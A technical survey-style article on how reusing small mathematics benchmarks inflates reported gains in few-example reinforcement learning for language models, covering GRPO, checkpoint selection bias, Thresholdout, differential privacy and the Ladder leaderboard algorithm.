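# Overfitting through evaluation reuse in small-sample reinforcement learning for language models

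## Reinforcement learning on few problems, and how test sets get reused

Overfitting through evaluation reuse is a statistical error that grows as researchers repeatedly use the same test problems while developing a model. Each time they see the scores, they may use them to make a later choice, such as which version of the model to keep. The final score then partly reflects how well those choices happened to suit that set of problems, and the model would tend to score lower on new problems from the same source. The error can grow larger when the test set is smaller. Research on small language models is prone to this error because researchers often train on very few problems, sometimes only one, and test the model on mathematics contests of thirty or forty questions.

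### How the training works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a way of training language models on tasks that software can mark automatically, such as mathematics problems with known answers. The model writes several complete solutions to each problem. The solutions differ because the model picks each word at random, according to probabilities it computes. A program extracts the final answer from each solution and awards 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 if it does not, regardless of the reasoning. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the rewarded solutions more likely and the others less likely, and the process repeats.

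The usual algorithm for the adjustment is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network of similar size to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and takes the average reward of the group as its yardstick. For a group of $G$ solutions with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of solution $i$ is

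$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every word of a solution gets the same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* took its rewards from a trained reward model, which RLVR replaces with the 0–1 check.

Suppose the model writes eight solutions to a problem and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times 0.75}=0.433$. Each correct solution gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433=1.73$ and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433=-0.58$, so the eight advantages sum to zero. If only one of the eight were correct, its advantage would be 2.65, so a rare success has a larger effect on the update than a common one. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the problem contributes nothing to the update. The update weights each advantage by the ratio of the new model's probability for the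 solution to the old model's. This ratio is clipped to a narrow band around 1 to keep each step small, and another term penalises drift from a reference model.

Few-example RL is RLVR with a training set of one problem or at most a few dozen. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) filled a batch of 128 with copies of a single problem and sampled eight solutions to each copy, for 1,024 solutions per step. Accuracy on that problem reached its ceiling before step 100, but benchmark scores kept rising for more than a thousand steps. Once training accuracy levels off, it no longer shows researchers when to stop. They also can't split one problem into training and validation sets, so the benchmark scores become the obvious guide.

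### The test sets

Most of the measurement rests on a few public sets of mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | Contents | Problems | Weight of one problem (points) | Largest standard error with one answer per problem (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | American Invitational Mathematics Examination, two papers of 15 | 30 | 3.3 | 9.1 |
| AMC 2023 | US secondary-school contest problems | 40 or 83, by version | 2.5 or 1.2 | 7.9 or 5.5 |
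| Minerva Math | Undergraduate science and mathematics from MIT course material | 272 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| MATH-500 | Selection from the 5,000 test problems of the MATH dataset | 500 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| OlympiadBench | Text-only olympiad mathematics in English | 675 | 0.15 | 1.9 |

The last column gives the standard error, $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$ for a score $s$ on $n$ problems, which is largest when the score is 50%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing a standard error beside every score. Wang and colleagues describe an AMC set of 40 problems, but *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) appears to use the 83-problem version, since its untrained 4-billion-parameter model solves 78.31% of the set within 32 tries, which is 65 problems out of 83.

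The small-model papers of 2026 still rely on these sets. *Learning from Hard Prompts* uses AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026 together with AMC, Minerva, OlympiadBench and MATH. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) uses nearly the same list plus two rounds of the Harvard–MIT tournament. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) uses AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500, AMC and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. *DataFlex-RL* (2026) mixes five mathematics sets with seven from logic and science. One remedy for the small size of AIME is to pool years, as *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) does by combining the contests of 2022 to 2025 and half of 2026 into a set of 135 problems.

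Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, and avg@k estimates it by averaging correctness over k answers per problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k tries, and for larger k it can be far higher than pass@1. The 8-billion-parameter base model in *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation* has an avg@16 of 25.4% on AIME 2024 and a pass@16 of 60.0%.

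### Routes of reuse

Researchers reuse test sets most directly when they use them to choose a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at one step of training. Wang and colleagues saved one every 20 steps over 2,000 steps, about 100 in all for their main model. They state that by default they report the checkpoint with the best average over the six benchmarks on which they measure the gain. In two of their analyses they take the best checkpoint for each benchmark separately, so the MATH-500 and AIME scores in one row can belong to different models. *Where Groups Split* (2026) defines its best accuracy as the maximum of a trailing window of five checkpoints. Other papers show that choosing checkpoints by test score is avoidable. *AIPO* (2026) picks checkpoints on a validation split held out from the training problems and applies the same rule to every competing method, and *Residual Advantage*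 (2026) evaluates the model at the end of the second pass through the data.

Choosing hyperparameters, the settings of the training run, by their test scores is a second way to overfit the test set. Mandujano Reyes (2026) points out in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* that sweeps and ablations usually compare many models on the same questions at once, so the results need a correction for the number of comparisons. Selection does harm when the settings perform about equally, because noise then decides the ranking. The differences are much larger in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026), which includes a sweep of one setting over four values, with AIME 2024 scores of 7.9%, 20.8%, 47.1% and 0.0%. Choosing by scores on a different contest would give the same winner.

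In few-example RL, researchers have to choose which problems to train on. Wang and colleagues ranked 1,209 candidates by how much the model's accuracy on each had varied during an earlier training run, a measure that doesn't use the benchmarks. They then trained separately on each of fourteen of these problems and got MATH-500 scores between 45.0% and 74.4%. Their headline result uses the problem with the highest score. *Beyond Variance* (2026) picks two training problems by measuring how often the model solves each candidate, and draws some of its candidates from AIME 2025. One of the two chosen problems came from that contest, and the evaluation leaves it out.

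Researchers also choose prompts and decoding settings. Decoding turns the model's probabilities into text, and its main settings are temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, and top-p, which cuts off the least likely words. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tabulated the AIME 2024 settings behind 21 published models and found temperatures from 0 to 0.7 and from 1 to 64 answers per problem. In their own tests, changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p moved them by up to 8. They advise using each model's best temperature, which is fair to the models but adds another search over the test problems unless the researcher tunes the temperature on other problems.

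Overfitting can also happen more slowly, through publication. A method that raises AIME 2024 scores gets written up and becomes the baseline for the next paper, while a method that fails to raise them mostly goes unpublished. After enough rounds, the surviving methods have been repeatedly selected on the same 30 problems, even if no author did anything wrong. Hochlehnert and colleagues see a sign of this in the lower scores of RL-trained models on AIME 2025.

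The last route is training on the test problems. Test-time reinforcement learning rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, so it needs no answer key. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in *Phantom Gains* that its users normally run it on the unlabelled test set. Test problems can also end up in the training data by accident. Of the 135 pooled AIME problems in *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer*, 53 also appear in DAPO, the collection the models had trained on. This overlap had little visible effect on the results. Removing those problems and two from the validation set changed one GRPO-trained model's score from 77.0% to 76.9% and another's from 73.6% to 72.7%.

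Even with a single training problem, saving 100 checkpoints under each of four hyperparameter settings and evaluating them at three temperatures produces 1,200 scores to choose from. The choices are also usually adaptive, because the researcher uses earlier scores on the same problems to decide what to try next. This makes the effective number of comparisons hard to count, and a separate body of theory covers which guarantees still hold when choices are adaptive.

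### Five sources of a higher score

When a model scores higher after training, the simplest explanation is that it has improved and would also score higher on new problems from the same kind of source. RLVR can produce this kind of improvement. *DataFlex-RL* reports that training Llama-3.1-8B with 12 seeds raised its overall score on twelve benchmarks from 10.9% to 21.1%, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 7.8 to 12.3 points. That gain is too large and consistent to be explained by luck in the sampled answers.

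The second source is chance, which can change results even without training. Xu and colleagues evaluated an untrained-further Qwen3-8B twice on 200 problems from MATH-500, each time using the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. Between the two passes, the model appeared to learn six problems and forget nine. Most of these changes occurred because the server processes requests in batches, which slightly alters the arithmetic.

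The third source is selection on the test set, by any of the routes above. Chance alone can raise or lower a score, but selection biases the reported scores upward because the researcher keeps the lucky ones and discards the unlucky ones.

The fourth source is an understated baseline, which inflates the measured gain. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes papers that report pass@k for the trained model but allow the base model far fewer tries. The base model of Wang and colleagues averages 17.6% over six benchmarks as downloaded, and 19.6% when their training software saves it at a higher numerical precision. They measure gains from the lower figure. The two-point difference matters little for a gain of 18 points but would matter a great deal for a gain of three. Formatting can also lower a baseline,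 because a model that knows an answer scores zero if the checking program cannot read it. Training that only fixes the format then looks like new mathematical skill. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gain from some training problems to such format fixes. Some models improve even with rewards that carry no information about right answers.

The fifth is contamination, which means that benchmark problems or their solutions were in the model's earlier training data. Reinforcement learning may then bring out memorized answers, and the gain would be smaller on problems that weren't in that data. Xu and colleagues call MATH-500 thoroughly contaminated and report AIME 2026 separately, because that contest took place after March 2025, the cutoff for Qwen3-8B's training data.

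Each source of error needs a different check. Sampling new answers to the same problems shows how much of a score was luck, but it doesn't detect contamination, because a model that has memorized the problems will still remember them. Testing on new problems addresses contamination and selection, but it doesn't correct a baseline score that is too low because of a broken answer format.

### Two kinds of noise

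Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. What a researcher wants to know is the population accuracy, the accuracy over that whole source. Let $p_i$ be the chance that the model answers problem $i$ correctly, and suppose it answers each of $n$ problems $k$ times. The variance of the score is then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score})=\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(p_i)+\frac{\operatorname{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{k}\right).$$

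The first term comes from the draw of problems. An easy contest raises the score no matter how many answers are sampled, and only adding problems reduces this effect. The second term is the noise of sampled answers, which shrinks as $k$ grows. If the $p_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first term is 1/12 and the second is 1/6 divided by $k$. Going from one answer per problem to four then halves the total variance, but no number of answers can remove more than two thirds of the single-answer variance. Lowering the temperature does not solve this. Miller shows that it can turn the noise of sampled answers into noise from the draw of problems, and in a true-or-false example it triples the part that resampling cannot reduce.

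For example, with 30 AIME problems, $k=8$ answers to each, and a mean within-problem variance $\operatorname{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]$ of 0.10, sampling the answers contributes a standard error of $\sqrt{0.10/(30\times 8)}=0.020$, or 2 points. If the model averages 20%, the within-problem and between-problem variances add up to $0.2\times 0.8=0.16$. The between-problem variance is therefore 0.06, and the draw of problems contributes a standard error of $\sqrt{0.06/30}=0.045$, or 4.5 points. Raising $k$ from 8 to 64 would cut the first standard error to 0.7 points and leave the second unchanged.

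The draw of problems adds less noise to a comparison of two similar models than to either model's score. Such models find the same problems easy and the same ones hard, so most of this noise cancels when the researcher takes the difference problem by problem. Sida Wang (2025) measured this across many pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. On MATH-500, the draw typically contributes less than half as much standard error to the difference as the sampled answers do. For two training runs from the same checkpoint, scored on a software-engineering benchmark, the ratio was about one sixth. Wang also warns against judging noise by the fluctuations in a training curve. Every point on the curve uses the same questions, so the fluctuations show noise from the sampled answers but not from the draw.

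The cancellation is rarely complete. One checkpoint may happen to suit these 30 problems slightly better than its neighbour, even if the two perform equally well over the whole source of problems. Sampling more answers per problem will measure that advantage more precisely but won't remove it, and a researcher who chooses checkpoints by benchmark score will select for it.

### The best of many noisy scores

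How much selection inflates a score follows from a short calculation. Suppose $K$ checkpoints are equally good and each observed score equals the common population accuracy plus a normal error $\varepsilon_i$ with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The researcher reports the highest score. Its expected excess is $\operatorname{E}[M]$, where $M$ is the largest of the $K$ errors. For any positive number $t$,

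$$e^{t\operatorname{E}[M]}\le \operatorname{E}\left[e^{tM}\right]\le\sum_{i=1}^{K}\operatorname{E}\left[e^{t\varepsilon_i}\right]=K e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality. The second holds because the largest of several positive numbers cannot exceed their sum, and the last uses the standard formula for a normal variable. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives $\operatorname{E}[M]\le (\ln K)/t+t\sigma^2/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2\ln K}/\sigma$, which yields

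$$\operatorname{E}[M]\le\sigma\sqrt{2\ln K}.$$

For independent errors, the exact expectation is somewhat below the bound. It is $1.54\sigma$ for 10 scores, $2.51\sigma$ for 100 and $3.24\sigma$ for 1,000, against bounds of $2.15\sigma$, $3.03\sigma$ and $3.72\sigma$. The inflation therefore grows quickly at first, and ten scores produce almost half as much as a thousand.

With the AIME figures above, $\sigma$ is 2.04 points. The best of 100 equally good checkpoints with independent errors will score about 5.1 points above its true accuracy, and the bound is 6.2. Papers report smaller gains than this. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), for example, reports a lead of 2.9 points over the strongest baseline on AIME 2026. With 500 problems, and the same eight answers per problem and within-problem variance, $\sigma$ falls to 0.5 points and the inflation to about 1.3.

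Correlated errors reduce the inflation. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, each error splits into a part that all checkpoints share and a part of its own. The shared part moves every score equally and cannot affect which one is highest, so the expected excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. The 5.1 points become 3.6 at a correlation of 0.5 and 1.6 at 0.9. For the same reason, the calculation sets $\sigma$ to the 2 points from sampling answers and leaves out the 4.5 points from the draw of problems. The sampling errors are close to independent because each checkpoint writes new answers. Combining both sources gives a standard error of 4.9 points, and treating that error as independent across checkpoints would predict an inflation of 12 points. But if the checkpoints share the draw completely, their total errors have a correlation of 0.83, and multiplying by $\sqrt{1-0.83}$ brings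 the inflation back to about 5 points.

Real checkpoints also differ in quality, which lowers the bias further because the highest score then more often belongs to a truly better model. If their true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, the same calculation gives an overstatement of about 2.3 points for the best of 100. Researchers can also estimate the selection bias directly, without assuming any of these quantities. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which concerns training on written solutions instead of rewards, splits the evaluation items into two halves, chooses a checkpoint on one half and scores it on both. The estimate of the bias is the gain on the first half minus the gain on the second.

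## The reusable holdout and the Ladder: what theory guarantees

Adaptive data analysis is a field of statistics and computer science that studies repeated queries to the same data, where each answer can guide the next query. The field treats a benchmark as a holdout, a set of data that researchers keep out of training and use to estimate accuracy. Every request for a model's score is a query to the holdout. Researchers in the field have worked out how many queries a holdout of a given size can answer reliably, and they have developed ways of answering that increase this number.

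### Models fixed in advance

Suppose a researcher fixes a model first and then draws $n$ problems at random from some source. Let $s$ be the model's score on those problems and $p$ its population accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

$$\Pr(|s-p|>\tau)\le 2e^{-2n\tau^2}.$$

The inequality needs only independent problems that each contribute a number between 0 and 1, so it holds for avg@k as well as for single answers. With $K$ models, the chance that at least one score is off by more than $\tau$ cannot exceed the sum of the $K$ separate chances, which is $2Ke^{-2n\tau^2}$. Statisticians call this step the union bound. Setting the sum equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\tau$ gives a margin of error that covers all $K$ models at once:

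$$\tau=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The margin of error grows slowly with the number of models because that number enters the formula through a logarithm. With 500 problems and 95% confidence, the margin is 6.1 points for one model and 9.1 points for a hundred. Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development*, use the same reasoning to calculate how large a test set must be. For a margin of 5 points at 95% confidence, their formulas require 738 problems to test one model and 1,659 to test a hundred models fixed in advance. Using a fresh test set for each of the hundred would take about 166,000 problems.

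A training run that saves 100 checkpoints without using the benchmark produces 100 models that do not depend on the test problems. The margin of 9.1 points holds for all of them together, including whichever one scores highest. But if the researcher sees those scores, changes the learning rate and trains again, the second run's models depend on the test problems through the scores, and Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to them.

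The union bound still works if it counts every model the researcher might have ended up testing. With one answer to each of 500 problems, a score can take 501 values. If every score influences the next choice, the researcher could arrive at any of $501^9$ tenth models, depending on the nine scores before it. A union bound over all of them gives a margin of 24 points for the tenth model, compared with 7.7 points for ten models fixed in advance. For the hundredth model, the margin is 79 points.

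### The majority-vote attack

Some strategies can extract as much from a list of scores as these wide margins allow, so the width is not just an artefact of crude counting. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes one such strategy for a test with $n$ true-or-false questions and hidden answers. The attacker knows nothing about the subject and proceeds as follows.

1. Submit $K$ answer sheets filled in by coin tosses, and note their scores.
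2. Keep the sheets that score at least 50%.
3. On each question, give the answer that most of the kept sheets give.

The score of a random sheet has a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt n)$, and the sheets in the upper half beat 50% by about $0.4/\sqrt n$ on average. A kept sheet is therefore right on a given question with probability of about $1/2+0.4/\sqrt n$. About $K/2$ sheets vote independently, so their combined lead for the right answer grows in proportion to $K/2$, while the random variation in the vote grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{K/2}$. The lead is about $0.56\sqrt{K/n}$ standard deviations, so the majority is right with probability of about $\Phi(0.56\sqrt{K/n})$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function.

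On a test of 500 questions, an attacker who combines random answer sheets based on their scores gets a final score of about 60% with 100 sheets and about 79% with 1,000. The attacker would still get 50% on new questions. Reporting the best single sheet would have given 55.6% with 100 sheets and 57.2% with 1,000. With $K$ sheets, choosing the best one inflates the score roughly as $\sqrt{\ln K}$, whereas combining them inflates it as $\sqrt K$, even though only the last submission depends on earlier scores.

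Rounding the published scores does little to stop the attack. Blum and Hardt prove that it works as long as the scores are accurate to within $1/\sqrt n$, which is 4.5 percentage points for 500 questions. Their simulation used 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The attack pushed that score well away from chance, while the final submission stayed at chance on the other 8,000 labels.

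Random guesses would almost never be right on AIME, where the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. But the attack needs only candidates that make different mistakes, and language models provide them.

### Thresholdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed Thresholdout, an algorithm that answers queries while revealing little about the holdout. The analyst can use the training data freely but can access the holdout only through the algorithm. A query is any rule that assigns each data point a number between 0 and 1, such as 1 if a model answers it correctly. Thresholdout's settings are a threshold $T$, a noise rate $\sigma$ and a budget $B$.

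1. Before the first query, add random noise to $T$ to get a working threshold.
2. For each query, compute its average on the training set and on the holdout.
3. If the two averages differ by no more than the working threshold plus fresh noise, return the training average.
4. Otherwise return the holdout average plus noise, reduce $B$ by one and draw new noise for the threshold.
5. Once $B$ reaches zero, stop answering.

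The noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric and has exponentially shrinking tails. Its scale is $\sigma$ for the answer, $2\sigma$ for the threshold and $4\sigma$ for the comparison. In step 3 the analyst learns only that the holdout roughly agrees with the training data. The analyst receives the holdout average, with noise added, only after overfitting the training set.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on 20,000 synthetic points, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin toss. They split the points evenly into a training set and a holdout. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and was at least one standard deviation in size. From these it took the 500 with the strongest training correlations and predicted each label by their vote. No classifier can be expected to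 beat 50% on new data of this kind, but this one averaged over 63% on both the training set and the ordinary holdout across 100 runs. When the analyst could use the holdout only through Thresholdout, the overfitting to the holdout disappeared, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points, the threshold used.

A second experiment tested whether Thresholdout also hides real patterns. Dwork and colleagues shifted the mean of 20 attributes by 0.06 in the direction of the label. The best possible classifier for this data is right 60.6% of the time, less than the spurious 63% in the first experiment. The analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

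For these runs, Dwork and colleagues used less noise than their proof requires, and they say the proof's values are not meant for direct use. The theorem would require about 1.4 million holdout items to keep 100 answers within 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence, even with a budget of one.

Few-example RL raises a further difficulty for Thresholdout, which compares the holdout with the training data. A model trained on one problem soon solves that problem every time, so its training accuracy would be near 100% and its benchmark accuracy far lower. Almost every query would then use up budget. The theorem does not require the comparison to use training data, so a researcher could use a separate set of validation problems instead.

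### Differential privacy and the square-root cost

Thresholdout owes its guarantee to differential privacy, a condition that computer scientists developed to protect individuals' records. A randomised algorithm $A$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two data sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one item and any set $O$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[A(S)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(S')\in O].$$

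Nobody who sees the output of a differentially private procedure can tell with much confidence whether a particular item was in the data. The same property limits overfitting, because a model can overfit a holdout only by depending on the particular items in it. Suppose a private procedure uses the holdout to produce a model. Swapping one holdout problem for a fresh one changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. The model's expected score on the original problem is therefore at most $e^\varepsilon$ times what it would have been had the procedure never used that problem. Without that use, the problem would have been new to the model, and the expected score on it would equal the expected population accuracy. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and a population accuracy of 50%, the holdout overstates accuracy by at most 2.6 points on average.

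Privacy suits adaptive work for two reasons. An analyst can use private answers in any way, including to design the next query, without weakening the guarantee. The privacy losses from several answers also add up predictably. Replacing one problem changes an average over $n$ problems by at most $1/n$, so Laplace noise of scale $\sigma$ makes a single answer private with $\varepsilon=1/(n\sigma)$. The total loss for $K$ answers grows roughly as $\sqrt K/(n\sigma)$, which stays small until $K$ approaches the order of $n^2$. By comparison, the majority-vote attack can make exact answers unreliable after only about $n$ queries. Thresholdout can answer exponentially many queries if overfitting is rare enough that the number of queries exceeding the threshold stays below the order of $n^2$.

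Accurate answers to $K$ arbitrary adaptive queries require a holdout whose size grows as $\sqrt K$. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no computationally efficient method can accurately answer more than about $n^3$ adaptive queries with a holdout of size $n$. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered this limit to the order of $n^2$, which matches what adding noise can achieve. If the queries are fixed in advance, a holdout can answer exponentially many.

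Both proofs construct an analyst who reconstructs the hidden data from the answers. Hardt and Ullman's analyst recovers one item at a time, using about $n^2$ queries for each. Once the analyst knows almost all the items, they can easily ask a question whose answer on the sample differs from its answer on the population. The analyst identifies the items using fingerprinting codes, which come from the fight against film piracy. A company marks every customer's copy differently, so that even a pirate copy spliced together from several originals can be traced to at least one of the pirates. Steinke and Ullman use an interactive version, in which the company cancels each pirate's subscription on discovery and continues with the rest. This reduces the number of queries by a factor of $n$.

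The impossibility results assume the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. They also assume that each data item carries enough detail, and that the analyst knows the true population and is trying to defeat the method. A researcher tuning a learning rate doesn't know the population and isn't trying to defeat the method. The results therefore rule out a general guarantee that requires fewer resources, but they don't indicate how much anyone will overfit.

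### Short transcripts

A second route to a guarantee counts what the analyst has learned. If everything that reached the analyst from the holdout fits into $b$ bits, there are at most $2^b$ possible histories and so at most $2^b$ models that the analyst could have produced. Dwork and colleagues apply the union bound to these histories. Combined with Hoeffding's inequality, it gives the margin

$$\tau=\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

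This is the same correction as counting the $501^9$ possible tenth models. It needs no added noise and is useful when the answers are short. Dwork and colleagues used it to build a second algorithm, SparseValidate, which answers each query with yes or no and stops after $B$ warnings of overfitting. With $m$ queries in total, there are at most $m^B$ possible histories, far fewer than the $2^m$ sequences of yes and no.

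*The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) considers a researcher who is looking for one hypothesis that works. The holdout returns only whether each hypothesis passes, and the researcher stops at the first success. Every earlier answer was no, so the researcher tries the same hypotheses as someone who assumed that each attempt had failed. That sequence does not depend on the holdout, so the ordinary union bound applies, and a hundred adaptive attempts need no larger a correction than a hundred fixed ones.

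An RL researcher could work this way by asking only whether a new recipe beats the baseline by, say, three points. Measuring the winning recipe's true gain would require a second holdout, which Nakkiran and Błasiok also recommend.

### The Ladder

A leaderboard only has to report the best score so far, which is easier than answering arbitrary queries. Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, uses this fact. It publishes a new score only if that score beats the current best by more than a fixed step $\eta$, and it rounds the published score to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise, it repeats the current best.

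Few submissions can then release new information. A score cannot rise past 100%, so with a step of 5 points the Ladder can publish at most about 20 improvements, however many models people submit. A list of which submissions set a record and what the rounded records were is enough to reconstruct the whole history. This list takes about $(1/\eta)\log(K/\eta)$ bits, whereas a list of all the exact scores takes about $K\log n$.

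The step involves a trade-off. A small step makes the published score more precise but allows more improvements, and each improvement leaks something about the test set. With the best choice of step, Blum and Hardt prove that the error is at most of order

$$\left(\frac{\log(Kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3},$$

for any strategy whatever. A leaderboard that publishes every score can be wrong by the order of $\sqrt{K/n}$ after a majority-vote attack. No leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of $\sqrt{\log K/n}$, even for models fixed in advance. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, narrows the gap with a randomised version, whose error shrinks as $n^{-0.4}$ instead of $n^{-1/3}$.

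When Blum and Hardt ran the majority-vote attack on the Ladder, they let the attacker keep every random sheet that set a new record. The final score was no more inflated than the best random sheet's score. Each record makes the next one harder to reach, so $K$ random sheets produce only about $\log K$ records, and the attacker has few votes to combine.

For practical use, Blum and Hardt also give a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. It publishes an improvement if the new model beats the old one by more than one standard error of the difference, computed problem by problem. For example, if two models disagree on 50 of 500 problems, the new one must lead by more than about 1.4 points, which means at least eight problems. This test is lenient, roughly equivalent to a significance level of 0.15, and Blum and Hardt call it a heuristic because choosing models adaptively invalidates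 the usual interpretation of that level.

The Ladder protects one sequence of improvements at a time. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) considers participants who open several accounts, each with its own record, and finds that the test set must grow in proportion to the number of accounts. Ten research groups that each track their own best score and read one another's papers are in much the same position.

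Blum and Hardt also use the Ladder to explain why reused test sets sometimes remain reliable. People who react only when a model clearly beats the previous best are in effect using the Ladder, even if they can see every score. This applies only partly to few-example RL, because researchers who look at a benchmark curve every 20 steps and keep the highest point are reacting to small differences as well as large ones.

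### Several benchmarks at once

The Ladder assumes that everyone agrees on which model is best. RL papers usually report five or more benchmarks, and a model that leads on one may trail on another. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, study a leaderboard that lets users choose how much weight each benchmark gets. After each submission, it reports the best weighted score so far, so it must keep a separate record for every set of weights.

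Suppose one model has error rates of 10% and 90% on two benchmarks, and a second has 40% on both. With equal weights, the second model is better, with an average error of 40% against 50%. A third model with error rates of 90% and 10% only ties the first at equal weights, but it is by far the best if only the second benchmark counts. All three models set a record under some weighting, and each record reveals something about the test problems. Allouah and Duchi define the frontier capacity as the largest number of models that can set such records one after another, each by a given margin.

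Their main theorem fixes a small target error and asks how the test set must grow with the number of submissions $K$ and the number of benchmarks $d$:

$$n_\star=\begin{cases}\Theta_d(\log K) & \text{for any fixed } d,\\ \Theta(\sqrt K) & \text{when } d\ge C\log K.\end{cases}$$

Here $n_\star$ is the size of the smallest sufficient test set, $C$ is a constant, and $\Theta$ means growth at that rate up to constant factors, which in the first line may depend on $d$. With a fixed number of benchmarks, the Ladder keeps its advantage in principle. But between the two cases, the extra test data needed to handle adaptivity grows exponentially with $d$. Once the number of benchmarks is comparable to the logarithm of the number of submissions, a leaderboard needs as much test data as answering arbitrary adaptive queries. The square-root growth in test set size remains even if the leaderboard only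 identifies an approximate winner and publishes no scores.

The proof of the lower bound hides an arbitrary query inside each submission. The attacker constructs the models so that each new one is certain to be best under some weighting, by enough of a margin that it stays best despite small changes in its score. Those small changes encode the answer to the query. Because the leaderboard has to report each new record, the attacker learns the answer every time.

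Allouah and Duchi then attacked snapshots of four real language-model leaderboards, each with five to ten criteria. They took two existing models with complementary mistakes and built thousands of random routers, which choose one of the two models for each prompt. They could score the routers from archived results without running any model. As in the original attack, the final router took a majority vote of the routers that looked good.

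The experiment compared scalar feedback with Pareto feedback. Under scalar feedback, the attacker sees a score only when a router sets a new record on the overall average. Under Pareto feedback, the attacker sees a router's scores on all tasks unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on one. The table shows the results over 250 trials. The score gap is the 90th percentile of the largest difference between the best published score and the best score on held-out prompts. A false winner is a final router that ranks first on the reused prompts but not on the held-out ones.

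| Leaderboard | Random routers | Score gap, Pareto (points) | Score gap, scalar (points) | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 32,768 | 6.4 | 3.9 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 2,048 | 10.5 | 7.2 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 32,768 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 32,768 | 11.9 | 3.5 | 100.0% | 61.2% |

No final router ranked first on the held-out prompts. Requiring a minimum improvement before releasing feedback reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. With a minimum of half a point on HELM Capabilities, false winners still appeared in 66.8% of trials under Pareto feedback, compared with 8.4% under scalar feedback. The scalar column of the table also shows that publishing only new record scores gives weak protection when an attacker can make thousands of submissions and no minimum improvement is required.

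These attacks demonstrate a vulnerability, but Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development encounters it. Much depends on which comparisons researchers make. If they compare models on one benchmark at a time, the frontier capacity for $d$ benchmarks and a margin $\gamma$ is only $1+d\lfloor 1/\gamma\rfloor$, or 121 for six benchmarks and a margin of 5 points. If they may also average any subset of the six, they have 63 averages to choose from, and the paper's general bound allows at most 2,584 records. For arbitrary weights, the bound is about 86 million.

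Wang and colleagues choose their main checkpoint by its average score on six fixed benchmarks, which is a single weighting. Choosing a checkpoint separately for each benchmark adds a few more scores to track, but it adds far less risk of overfitting than choosing the weights freely would. Settling on the list of benchmarks after seeing the results gives researchers more ways to declare a winner.

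### Bounds at realistic test-set sizes

Most of these theorems leave out their constants, which makes them hard to apply to a particular benchmark. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) gives a version of the Ladder with an explicit margin. It was designed for AI agents that do machine-learning research but would work equally well for a person. After each submission, the researcher receives one bit indicating whether the model beat the best so far. The process stops after a set number of queries or a set number of improvements, whichever comes first.

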